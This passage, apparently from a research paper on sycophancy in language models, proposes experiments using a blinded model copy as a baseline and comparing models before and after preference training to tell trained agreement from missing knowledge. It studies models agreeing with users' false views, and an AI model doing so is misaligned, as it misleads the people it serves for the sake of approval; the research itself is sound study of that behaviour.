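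A blinded copy's answers are a baseline for both experiments. An instruction that only offsets the user's influence should return the model to the copy's answer. If the instruction makes the model more accurate than the copy, it must be adding something, such as considerations the copy overlooked. If it moves the model's answer past the copy's, away from the user's view, without improving accuracy, it has over-corrected.

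It is harder to tell whether a model agrees with the user because training rewarded agreement or because it lacks knowledge. Both explanations predict that the model will agree most on questions where it is unsure, which follows from Shapira and colleagues' formula in the case of training. Researchers could test the same model before and after preference training, using questions that both versions answer equally well when the user offers no opinion. An increase in agreement after training could not then be due to a loss of knowledge. To study the effect of assumptions, researchers could present the same false claim as an opinion ("I think Plath wrote this") and as an assumption ("this poem by Plath"), and see which version a consider-the-opposite prompt corrects.
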